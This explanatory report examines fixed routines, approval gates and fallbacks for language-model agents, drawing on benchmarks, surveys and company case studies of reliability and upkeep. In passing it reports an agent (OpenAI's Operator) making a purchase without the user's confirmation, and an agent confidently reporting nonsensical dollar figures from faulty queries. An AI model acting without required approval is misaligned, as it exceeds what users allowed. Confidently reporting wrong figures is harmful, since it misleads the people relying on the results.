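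A step-by-step agent can ask for approval before the refund and again before the email. But it might fail to ask. Rabanser and colleagues cite Operator, an OpenAI agent that made a purchase without the user's confirmation. An employee who has to approve every step may also stop reading the requests.

A better design pauses the routine just before the first irreversible step and shows the employee the order, the amount and the text of the email. The customer has to wait for approval. If the wait is long, the code should repeat its precondition checks afterwards, because someone else may have refunded the order in the meantime. The shop could save time by requiring approval only above a certain amount, but mistakes in smaller refunds would then go through unseen.

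Code can force an agent to pause for the user's confirmation. *Get Experience from Practice* (Feng, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) describes AgentRR, a system that records a task and replays it with "check functions". One function could block the network request for any payment that the user hasn't confirmed. The model can't skip this check, but the developer has to identify every action that counts as a payment.

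El Yadouni and Li designed TraceCompiler with a narrower rule, which adds a human step when an irreversible action has an argument that the system can't determine from past runs. Under that rule alone, a refund would go ahead without approval if the system could fill in every field, even if a value was wrong.

### When to abandon a routine

In several of these cases the agent would do better to stop partway and choose again. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) proves a general result about this in reinforcement learning, where an agent tries to maximise its return, the total reward it collects over time. The paper studies "options", routines that the agent can choose as if they were single actions. An option consists of the states where it can start, a rule for choosing actions, and a rule for stopping.

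Suppose the agent is partway through option o, has reached state s, and has the history h since the option began. Let Q(h, o) be the expected return if it finishes the option and then chooses options in its usual way. Let V(s) be the expected return if it chooses a new option now, also in its usual way. The agent should leave the option when:

Q(h, o) < V(s)

According to the theorem, an agent that follows this rule has at least as high an expected return from every state as one that always finishes its options. Its expected return is strictly higher from any state where it has some chance of interrupting an option, because the first interruption raises its expected return even if it never interrupts again. Each later interruption raises it further in the same way.

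In the shop, suppose a correct refund earns 10 points, a wrong one loses 50, and a correct refund after a question to the customer earns 8 because of the delay. If FIND_ORDER returns two kettles that are equally likely to be the right one, the expected score from continuing is 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 50 = −20. Leaving the routine to ask the customer earns 8, which is 28 points better than continuing. If this happens with 2% of requests, being able to leave the routine adds an average of 0.56 points per request.

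The guarantee holds only if the values are correct. If an agent wrongly estimates a 97% chance that the first kettle is the right one, it will value continuing at 0.97 × 10 − 0.03 × 50 = 8.2, which is more than 8, so it will continue. An agent can also wrongly leave a routine that is working, for example because it doubts that a refund went through, and then pay the refund again.

If each of the two estimates can be wrong by up to ε, the agent may leave the routine when continuing is actually worth up to 2ε more. With errors of up to 5 points, one unnecessary interruption could lose the agent 10 points, the value of a correct refund.

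Language-model agents don't usually calculate these values. They judge from the text in front of them whether to continue, and that judgement is often poor. Rabanser and colleagues found that newer models' stated confidence is closer to their actual success rate, but on GAIA, a benchmark of general assistant tasks, it hasn't become noticeably better at separating successful runs from failed ones. They asked for this confidence after each task, and judging a task still in progress may be even harder. After a silent error, the text may contain no sign of a problem, so the agent won't know to stop even if it reasons carefully.

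The theorem also assumes that the agent can compare the two values at every step without using any time or computation. If the shop asked the model to make this comparison after each step of REFUND_ORDER, it would bring back the model calls that the composite action was meant to remove. A precondition check approximates the comparison with less computation by stopping the code in one situation that the developer foresaw.

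### Web routines on unfamiliar sites

Most experiments on changed conditions use websites, where a new layout can break a saved sequence of clicks. In *Inducing Programmatic Skills for Agentic Tasks*, Wang, Gandhi and colleagues (2025) tested Agent Skill Induction (ASI), which saves such sequences as Python functions. They built functions on three simulated sites and tried them on real sites of the same kind, with ten queries for each.

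| Real site | Success without routines | Success with ASI | Average steps without → with |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target | 80.0% | 90.0% | 5.4 → 3.4 |
| Reddit | 40.0% | 76.7% | 4.8 → 4.4 |
| Google Maps | 63.3% | 93.3% | 7.4 → 4.4 |

Search functions transferred well, but a function for sorting products did not, because it chose from a drop-down menu and Target's site opens a sidebar instead. The agents often recognized that the function didn't fit and rarely tried to call it, so it helped that they were free to ignore it. When Wang and colleagues let the agents update their functions on the new sites, success stayed the same and the agents took slightly fewer steps.

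Ten queries per site is a small sample, and the difference on Target is a single query. Wang and colleagues also deliberately used only queries that looked up information, avoiding purchases and account changes, so their test doesn't cover failures such as a double refund.

A larger test was less favourable to fixed routines. *Beyond Domains* (He, Cui and colleagues, 2026) tested ASI with GPT-4.1 on Mind2Web, which covers 137 websites.

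| Test tasks | No routines | ASI, fixed | ASI, updated during the test |
|---|---|---|---|
| New tasks on familiar sites | 53.8% | 52.3% | 59.4% |
| New sites of a familiar kind | 56.2% | 54.9% | 58.7% |
| New kinds of site | 62.3% | 57.3% | 62.1% |

The agent did worse with fixed routines than with none in all three groups. The differences in the first two groups are small enough to be due to chance. The difference in the third group is about 2.2 standard errors if the test covered all 912 of its tasks. Updating the routines removed most or all of the loss, but the agent was then learning from the test tasks, which the agent without routines could not do.

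Agents also use saved routines less on unfamiliar sites. In *SkillWeaver* (2025), an agent explores a website, practises possible skills, and saves them as functions after testing and debugging them. In a trial on 60 Mind2Web tasks, He and colleagues found that agents reused routines from SkillWeaver, ASI and a third system, PolySkill, much less often as they moved to new sites and then to new kinds of site. Less reuse limits the harm that unsuitable routines can do, but it also reduces the benefit of saving routines.

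He and colleagues built a system that calls a routine only if the task and page layout are similar enough to those it came from. Otherwise, the model chooses each action. When they removed the similarity threshold, the agent made slightly fewer model calls, and its success on new kinds of site fell from 59.4% to 57.8%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The experiment is therefore only weak evidence that falling back to the model improves success.

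### A software upgrade and a replayed form

*SKILL.nb* (El Hattami, Chapados and Pal, 2026) tested fallback after a real software upgrade. The system stores each step of a routine as code, a written procedure and a goal, and checks the page before and after the step. If the code fails a check, the agent follows the written procedure. If that also fails, it works from the goal alone.

Researchers built routines for 180 tasks on version 15 of GitLab, a website for software projects, then used them unchanged on version 18, whose pages have a different structure. The table compares this with learning from scratch on version 18. The other two systems, Agent Workflow Memory and ReasoningBank, store their experience as text.

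| System | Learned on version 18 | Frozen from version 15 |
|---|---|---|
| SKILL.nb | 61.1% | 61.7% |
| ReasoningBank | 50.0% | 38.9% |
| Agent Workflow Memory | 48.9% | 34.4% |

Written advice can therefore go out of date too, even though the model doesn't have to follow it. El Hattami and colleagues found that the stored text often referred to particular buttons or positions on the page that the upgrade had changed. But neither of the two systems that got worse runs fixed code, so the test doesn't compare fixed routines with step-by-step agents.

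A separate test on 258 difficult tasks did include a code-only version, though without a software upgrade. The code-only version solved 31.0% of the tasks, compared with 38.4% for the full system, 33.3% with written procedures only and 32.6% without the checks. The gap between the full system and the code-only version is about 1.8 standard errors. The checks had a clearer effect on repairs. Without them, the rate at which updates broke something that had worked rose from 3.3% to 18.6%.

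AgentRR has a similar fallback, from a recorded script to a general plan, but there is much less evidence that it works. Feng and colleagues demonstrated it on one online form, using two recordings of a user filling it in. One check blocked the agent from entering a date after a gate number because neither recording used that order, although the form allowed it. Such a check would prevent an error if the order mattered, but would otherwise interrupt the task unnecessarily. Feng and colleagues report no success rates, so it's unclear how often the checks catch real errors or block valid actions.

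None of these experiments causes a failure between two steps of a composite action and then compares the outcome with that of the same agent calling the tools one at a time. How often each design issues double refunds, for example, is still unknown.

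## What deployment shows, and whether better models remove the need

Companies that run agents every day are better placed than benchmark designers to count failures such as double refunds, but few publish the numbers. Most of the evidence is practitioners' descriptions of their own systems or advice from vendors. Only a handful of firms report results from before and after a change.

### What practitioners say they do

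Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues surveyed 306 people who build agents and interviewed 20 teams between April and November 2025 (*Measuring Agents in Production*, 2025). Their main survey results cover the 86 responses about agents in production or pilot use.

Of the 60 people who answered a question about autonomy, 68% said their agent takes at most ten steps before a person intervenes, and 47% said it takes fewer than five. The 68% includes agents that take exactly ten steps, because the survey's chart groups the answers into 1–4 and 5–10 steps, although The Decoder, a technology news site, reports it as fewer than ten.

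A limit on steps is different from a fixed routine, since an agent that chooses its own ten steps and then waits for approval falls within the 68%. A composite action could also count as one step, however many tools it runs.

The interviews are more informative about fixed routines. In 16 of the 20 cases, the developers had set the sequence of tasks in advance. For example, an agent that prepares insurance approvals always looks up the patient's coverage, then reviews whether the treatment is medically necessary, then identifies risks, but it decides how to do each task. Only one team let its agent explore freely, in an isolated environment with automated checks. The teams said they had given their agents less autonomy to make them easier to control.

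With 60 answers, sampling error alone means the true figure could be anywhere from about 56% to 80%. Pan and colleagues also recruited many participants through their own networks and events, and they present the results as evidence of how practitioners think rather than as fixed estimates of how common each practice is. They studied only agents that had reached users. Failed projects may have used structured workflows just as often, so the study can't show that structure made these agents succeed.

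The survey suggests that composite actions would help most by reducing errors, since reliability was the main challenge teams reported. Many of these teams would gain little from saving a few seconds or tokens. Of 53 respondents, 66% could accept response times of minutes or longer, and the interviewed teams considered model costs negligible compared with the cost of the experts whose time the agents save.

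### What vendors recommend

*AGENTPERF06-BP03 Optimize meta-tool utilization and tool chaining*, part of Amazon's guidance for customers who build agents on AWS, recommends searching an agent's logs for sequences of calls that occur at least three times and pass data predictably from one step to the next. The developer then turns each sequence into a single composite action and offers it alongside the individual tools. In the prompt, the developer instructs the agent to prefer the composite action for routine operations and to use the individual tools for novel or unpredictable tasks.

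Three occurrences may justify looking at a sequence, but they are too few to decide what the routine should do. If 5% of requests need a particular branch, there is an 86% chance that none of the three runs will include it.

AWS also tells developers to monitor the composite action and compare it with the separate calls, but only on speed. That comparison would not catch a routine that quickly refunded the wrong order. AWS warns against composite actions that try to cover too many variations, because they become hard to maintain. It gives no measurements to support any of this advice and rates the risk of ignoring it as low.

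Salesforce goes further in its advice to customers of Agentforce, its platform for business agents. It tells them to write every decision they can as code, and to leave the model only what needs judgement, interpretation or natural language.

### Companies that moved steps into code

Salesforce based that advice on its own redesign of Agentforce. In the earlier version, the model chose every step, and even a simple conversation took at least three model calls. The same request could follow different routes, so a workflow that passed its tests might behave differently with customers. Salesforce's *A Practical Guide to Reliable AI Agents That Work* adds that the company's first agents did not always behave as intended, even with detailed prompts. The new version, generally available since February 2026, compiles a script into a graph of steps and calls the model only at certain points, such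 as where the script contains a prompt.

In a bank transfer, for example, code checks the two accounts, the amount and the transfer limit. The transfer tool doesn't appear in the model's list of tools until a variable shows that the checks have passed, so the model can't call it early. If the amount is over the limit, the model discusses the alternatives with the customer.

The new design can fail in other ways. One block of code runs before the model reasons and again after every tool call, so a developer who put a payment there could charge a customer several times in response to one message. The model can also keep calling an action if the condition that makes it available stays true. Another block, meant for checks after the model has finished, doesn't run if an action displays its result directly to the user. Salesforce explains how to avoid these faults but gives no failure rates for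 either version.

Rules can also be too rigid. Salesforce's *The "Intern" in the Machine* describes a customer-service agent that recommended competitors' software. Salesforce told it never to mention another company's product, but the agent then couldn't help customers connect Salesforce to software they already owned. Salesforce replaced the ban with a broader instruction to act in the customer's interest while still acting as a Salesforce employee. The ban restricted what the agent could say, not the order of its steps, but a fixed sequence can exclude valid requests in the same way.

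Morgan reports in *Is Salesforce Losing Confidence in LLMs?* that Salesforce's chief executive, Marc Benioff, put the accuracy of the company's agents at around 93% in 2025. Madhav Thattai, chief operating officer of Salesforce AI, later denied that the company had lost trust in language models, but said that "90% consistency is not okay" in industries such as finance and healthcare. Accuracy and consistency are different measures, and neither figure compares the two versions of Agentforce.

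Stripe's *Minions* describes how the payments company combines coding agents with ordinary code in a program called a blueprint. The agents write the software and repair failed tests, while ordinary code runs the style checks and submits the changes. If the tests still fail after a second attempt, the work goes to a person. Stripe merges more than 1,300 changes a week that these agents wrote and people reviewed.

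That number shows that the system does useful work on a large scale, but not how often the agents fail or whether they would fail more often without the blueprint. Stripe believes confining models to limited tasks makes the whole system more reliable, but hasn't published a comparison. Tunguz, an investor who copied the design for a personal agent, reports that 65% of the steps in its workflows ran without AI after six months. That figure measures how much of the work moved into code, not how well the agent performed.

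The clearest before-and-after results for fixed code are therefore still the faster responses of Amazon's warehouse agent and the check that stopped a workflow from freezing servers that were in use. Only the check concerns reliability, and it was a single step added to an existing workflow and did not replace a series of model decisions.

### A company that removed specialised tools

Vercel, a web-hosting company, did the opposite with d0, its agent for turning employees' questions into database queries. The first version had 18 specialised tools, which Vercel describes as fragile, slow and in need of constant maintenance. Vercel replaced them with a single tool that runs any command the model writes, so the model could search the files and decide how to build each query.

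ZenML's *Simplifying Text-to-SQL Agents by Removing 80% of Tools* (2025) reports that after Vercel removed most of its agent's tools, success with Claude Opus 4.5 rose from 80% to 100%. The agent also ran 3.5 times faster, took 42% fewer steps and used 37% fewer tokens. How much the higher success rate matters depends on the size of the test, since it would mean one more correct answer out of five questions, or 20 more out of 100. Vercel also simplified its prompts and the way it managed the model's context, so the smaller set of tools may not account for the whole improvement.

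Vercel's agent still reads files that define the company's business measures, so it doesn't have to decide what counts as revenue, for example. Vercel also says the agent has read-only access to the data. A bad query can therefore mislead an employee but can't damage the database, so letting the model choose the steps is safer here than when processing a refund.

### Keeping routines in working order

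Vercel's complaint about maintenance could apply to any composite action. Somebody has to notice when a tool changes, fix the routine and check that it works. This is easier if each routine has a named owner, especially when many agents share it. Stripe keeps nearly 500 tools on a central server, and a new one becomes available to hundreds of agents at once. A faulty composite action on such a server would become available to them just as quickly. Stripe limits this risk by giving each agent only a small selection of tools.

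The owner also needs regression tests, which rerun a set of past requests with known correct results after every change. In 15 of the 20 cases that Pan and colleagues studied, the team had no such set and relied on user feedback, live comparisons of two versions and monitoring. Some teams kept an old model running because a newer one had broken their workflow. A new model doesn't alter the code inside a composite action, but it may call the action at different times or with different arguments, so the tests have to cover the whole agent.

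Monitoring can reveal other problems. IPVM's *Every LLM Tool Call Needs an Output Budget* describes a record of which tools an agent calls, how often, how much text each returns and what it costs. Such a record could show that an agent keeps calling a composite action and then redoing the work with atomic tools. People also have to check some of the results, because the record won't show that a normal-looking refund went to the wrong order.

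Random checks can find common faults but easily miss rare ones. Suppose a shop makes 10,000 refunds a month and an employee checks 200 of them at random. If a fault affects 1% of refunds, the employee has an 87% chance of seeing at least one faulty refund that month. If it affects 0.1%, the chance is only 18%. Some of the teams that Pan and colleagues interviewed combine random checks with a second model that scores each answer, and send the least certain answers to an expert.

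Old routines that nobody removes also lengthen the list of tools the model has to read. GitHub reduced the default set for its coding assistant from 40 tools to 13, and added two systems that help the model find the right tool. Together, these changes raised success by 2 to 5 points on coding benchmarks and cut the average response time by 400 milliseconds in a live comparison. The results don't separate the effect of the shorter list from that of the two new systems.

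Upkeep can also change whether a routine is worth having. XY-Corp's function-calling routines recovered their compilation tokens after about 18 uses, but that calculation left out people's time. If a routine costs B to build and M a month to maintain, and each of its N monthly uses saves s, it breaks even after this many months:

T = B / (Ns − M)

If M is at least as large as Ns, the routine never pays for itself. Suppose the shop's refund routine takes 20 hours to build, at $100 an hour, and saves 5 cents in model calls on each of 10,000 monthly refunds, or $500 a month. The last column shows what happens if the price of model calls halves.

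| Monthly upkeep | Break-even when model calls save $500 a month | Break-even when they save $250 a month |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 months | 8 months |
| Half an hour ($50) | 4.4 months | 10 months |
| Three hours ($300) | 10 months | Never |

Errors can matter as much as either cost. If each wrong refund costs the shop $30, the routine saves another $300 a month by preventing ten of them, enough to pay for three hours of upkeep, or loses that amount by causing ten more. Ten refunds are only 0.1% of the monthly total, so the shop would need to measure its error rate precisely to know whether the routine was worth keeping.

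### Letting the model write a script for each task

Some developers expect stronger models to make stored routines unnecessary. One way to do this is programmatic tool calling, in which the model writes a short program that calls the tools:

1. The developer describes the tools to the model as functions that a program can call.
2. The model writes a program for the task, including any loops and conditions.
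3. A separate, restricted environment runs the program. When the program calls a tool, the result goes back to the program instead of to the model.
4. The model reads only the program's final output.

Suppose the shop wants to know which of its last 200 refunds went through without an email to the customer. An agent that calls one tool at a time might need hundreds of calls and would have to read every result. With programmatic tool calling, the model writes a loop that checks all 200 refunds and returns only those without an email. A composite action could do the same work only if somebody had anticipated the request.

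The model writes the program before seeing any results, so the program may take the first of two matching orders, as a composite action would. The model also writes a new program each time, so the steps can differ between runs and nobody has tested them. If a developer tests a successful program and saves it for later requests, it becomes a composite action.

Vercel's change to d0 is a close example because a model can combine several operations in one command. The company used the same approach for an agent that summarises sales calls. According to Vercel's *How to build agents with filesystems and bash*, the cost fell from about $1.00 to $0.25 per call, and the summaries improved. These results favour generated commands over the company's earlier tools, but they don't show how much repeated runs varied.

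Xu, Saghir and colleagues measured repeated success in their software-repair experiment and found that letting models write Python programs did not improve it. The strongest model they tested was Claude Sonnet 4.5, and newer models may write programs more consistently.

Developers can also let the model write the steps and use fixed code to check them. Conffab's *One Tool to Rule Them All*, a summary of a conference talk, describes an agent that writes Python and database queries. The agent had confidently reported nonsensical dollar figures because some of its queries added up the wrong groups of records. The developers wrote code that blocks any query missing the columns needed to group the records properly. The agent can override this check when there is a good reason, which lets valid but unusual queries run. A wrong query can also run if the agent overrides the check by mistake.

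### Whether newer models are more reliable

Rabanser and colleagues doubt that progress in models' abilities will be enough to make agents reliable. They tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on two benchmarks. Accuracy rose steadily over that period, but overall reliability, which they define as the average of consistency, predictability and robustness, improved only slightly. It improved moderately on τ-bench's customer-service tasks and barely on GAIA's open-ended ones.

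The same researchers maintain Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, which reports averages for the two benchmarks. Average accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0%, and average overall reliability ranges from 0.69 to 0.87 on a scale from 0 to 1.

| Model | Accuracy | Overall reliability | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most reliable | 74.6% | 0.87 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.94 |
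| Most accurate | 80.0% | 0.85 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.97 |
| GPT-5.5 | 71.1% | 0.84 | 0.72 | 0.82 | 0.96 |
| Least accurate | 16.7% | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.92 |

Among the 15 models, the more accurate ones tend to be more reliable overall, with a correlation of about 0.92. But ten extra points of accuracy go with a rise of only about 0.026 in the reliability score.

Most of that rise comes from predictability, which accounts for about three-quarters of the gap between the most reliable model and the least accurate one. The predictability score depends partly on accuracy. An agent that always reported 100% confidence would get a predictability score equal to its success rate, so its score would rise as it solved more tasks, even though its confidence still couldn't be used to tell its successes from its failures.

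Consistency is more relevant to composite actions, and it improved less. GPT-5.5 has the same overall consistency as the least accurate model, though the comparison is a little unfair because a model that fails most tasks every time also counts as consistent. But GPT-5.5's consistency also varied widely between the two benchmarks. Princeton's scores for it were 0.84 on one and 0.61 on the other. Smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models know more ways to solve a task, so their runs can vary more.

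Rabanser and colleagues accept the objection that a perfect model would be perfectly consistent, but consider it irrelevant while models still fail many tasks, because two models with the same accuracy can differ in consistency. Their study used one agent design for each benchmark, so another design might give different results.

The newest models in the study, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, were more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable on GAIA. Toloka, a company that supplies data for AI development, then tested GPT-5.6 on 711 business tasks and judged each run by whether it left the database in exactly the right state. Two versions of the model scored below GPT-5.5, Sol by about 4 points and Terra by 7 to 9, even though Sol beat GPT-5.5 on seven of eight public tests of agents.

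GPT-5.6 reliably failed some tasks that GPT-5.5 had reliably completed. In two-thirds of those failures, the agent took an unnecessary action or wrote a wrong value. A composite action would prevent extra steps within its sequence, but the model could still take an extra step afterwards or supply a wrong value at the start. A compiled workflow could prevent the extra step afterwards because its code also controls when to stop.

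In a separate analysis, Toloka found that new versions and higher reasoning settings mostly fix tasks that a model already passes on some runs. Of the tasks that a model failed every time, 93% to 99% still failed after an upgrade. If this pattern holds more widely, better models will remove many of the random errors that composite actions also remove, but will often keep getting the same procedures wrong. A routine written by somebody who knows the procedure could still help with those tasks, as Weber and Taneja's stored queries did when they answered five questions that Claude Sonnet 5 always got wrong. Such a routine could not be based on the model's own runs, because there would be no successful run to copy.

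Toloka has a commercial interest in showing that models need better testing. Toloka and Princeton both studied only models older than Claude Opus 5.5, so their results may not apply to the latest agents.

### Cheaper models and cheaper routines

Better models also reduce the work of writing and repairing routines. In the shop example, a routine that needs three hours of upkeep a month stops being worthwhile when the price of model calls halves. If a better model makes the repairs, leaving only half an hour of checking a month, the routine again breaks even after ten months, or sooner if the model also wrote the first version.

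The saving depends on how much checking the repairs need. The best agent in *Repo2Skill-Evo* scored 69.7% at updating skills, so a developer would still have needed to review its changes. A bad repair to a shared routine could also affect every agent that uses the routine.

Companies disagree more about how long they will need fixed steps than about whether to use them now. Salesforce compares today's agents to interns, who follow a script until they have shown they can work without one, and expects its scripts to become more flexible as agents improve. Pan and colleagues think frequent human oversight may continue by choice. Rabanser and colleagues say the answer depends on the agent's role, because an agent that succeeds 90% of the time and fails unpredictably may be a useful assistant when a person reviews its work but unacceptable when it acts alone.
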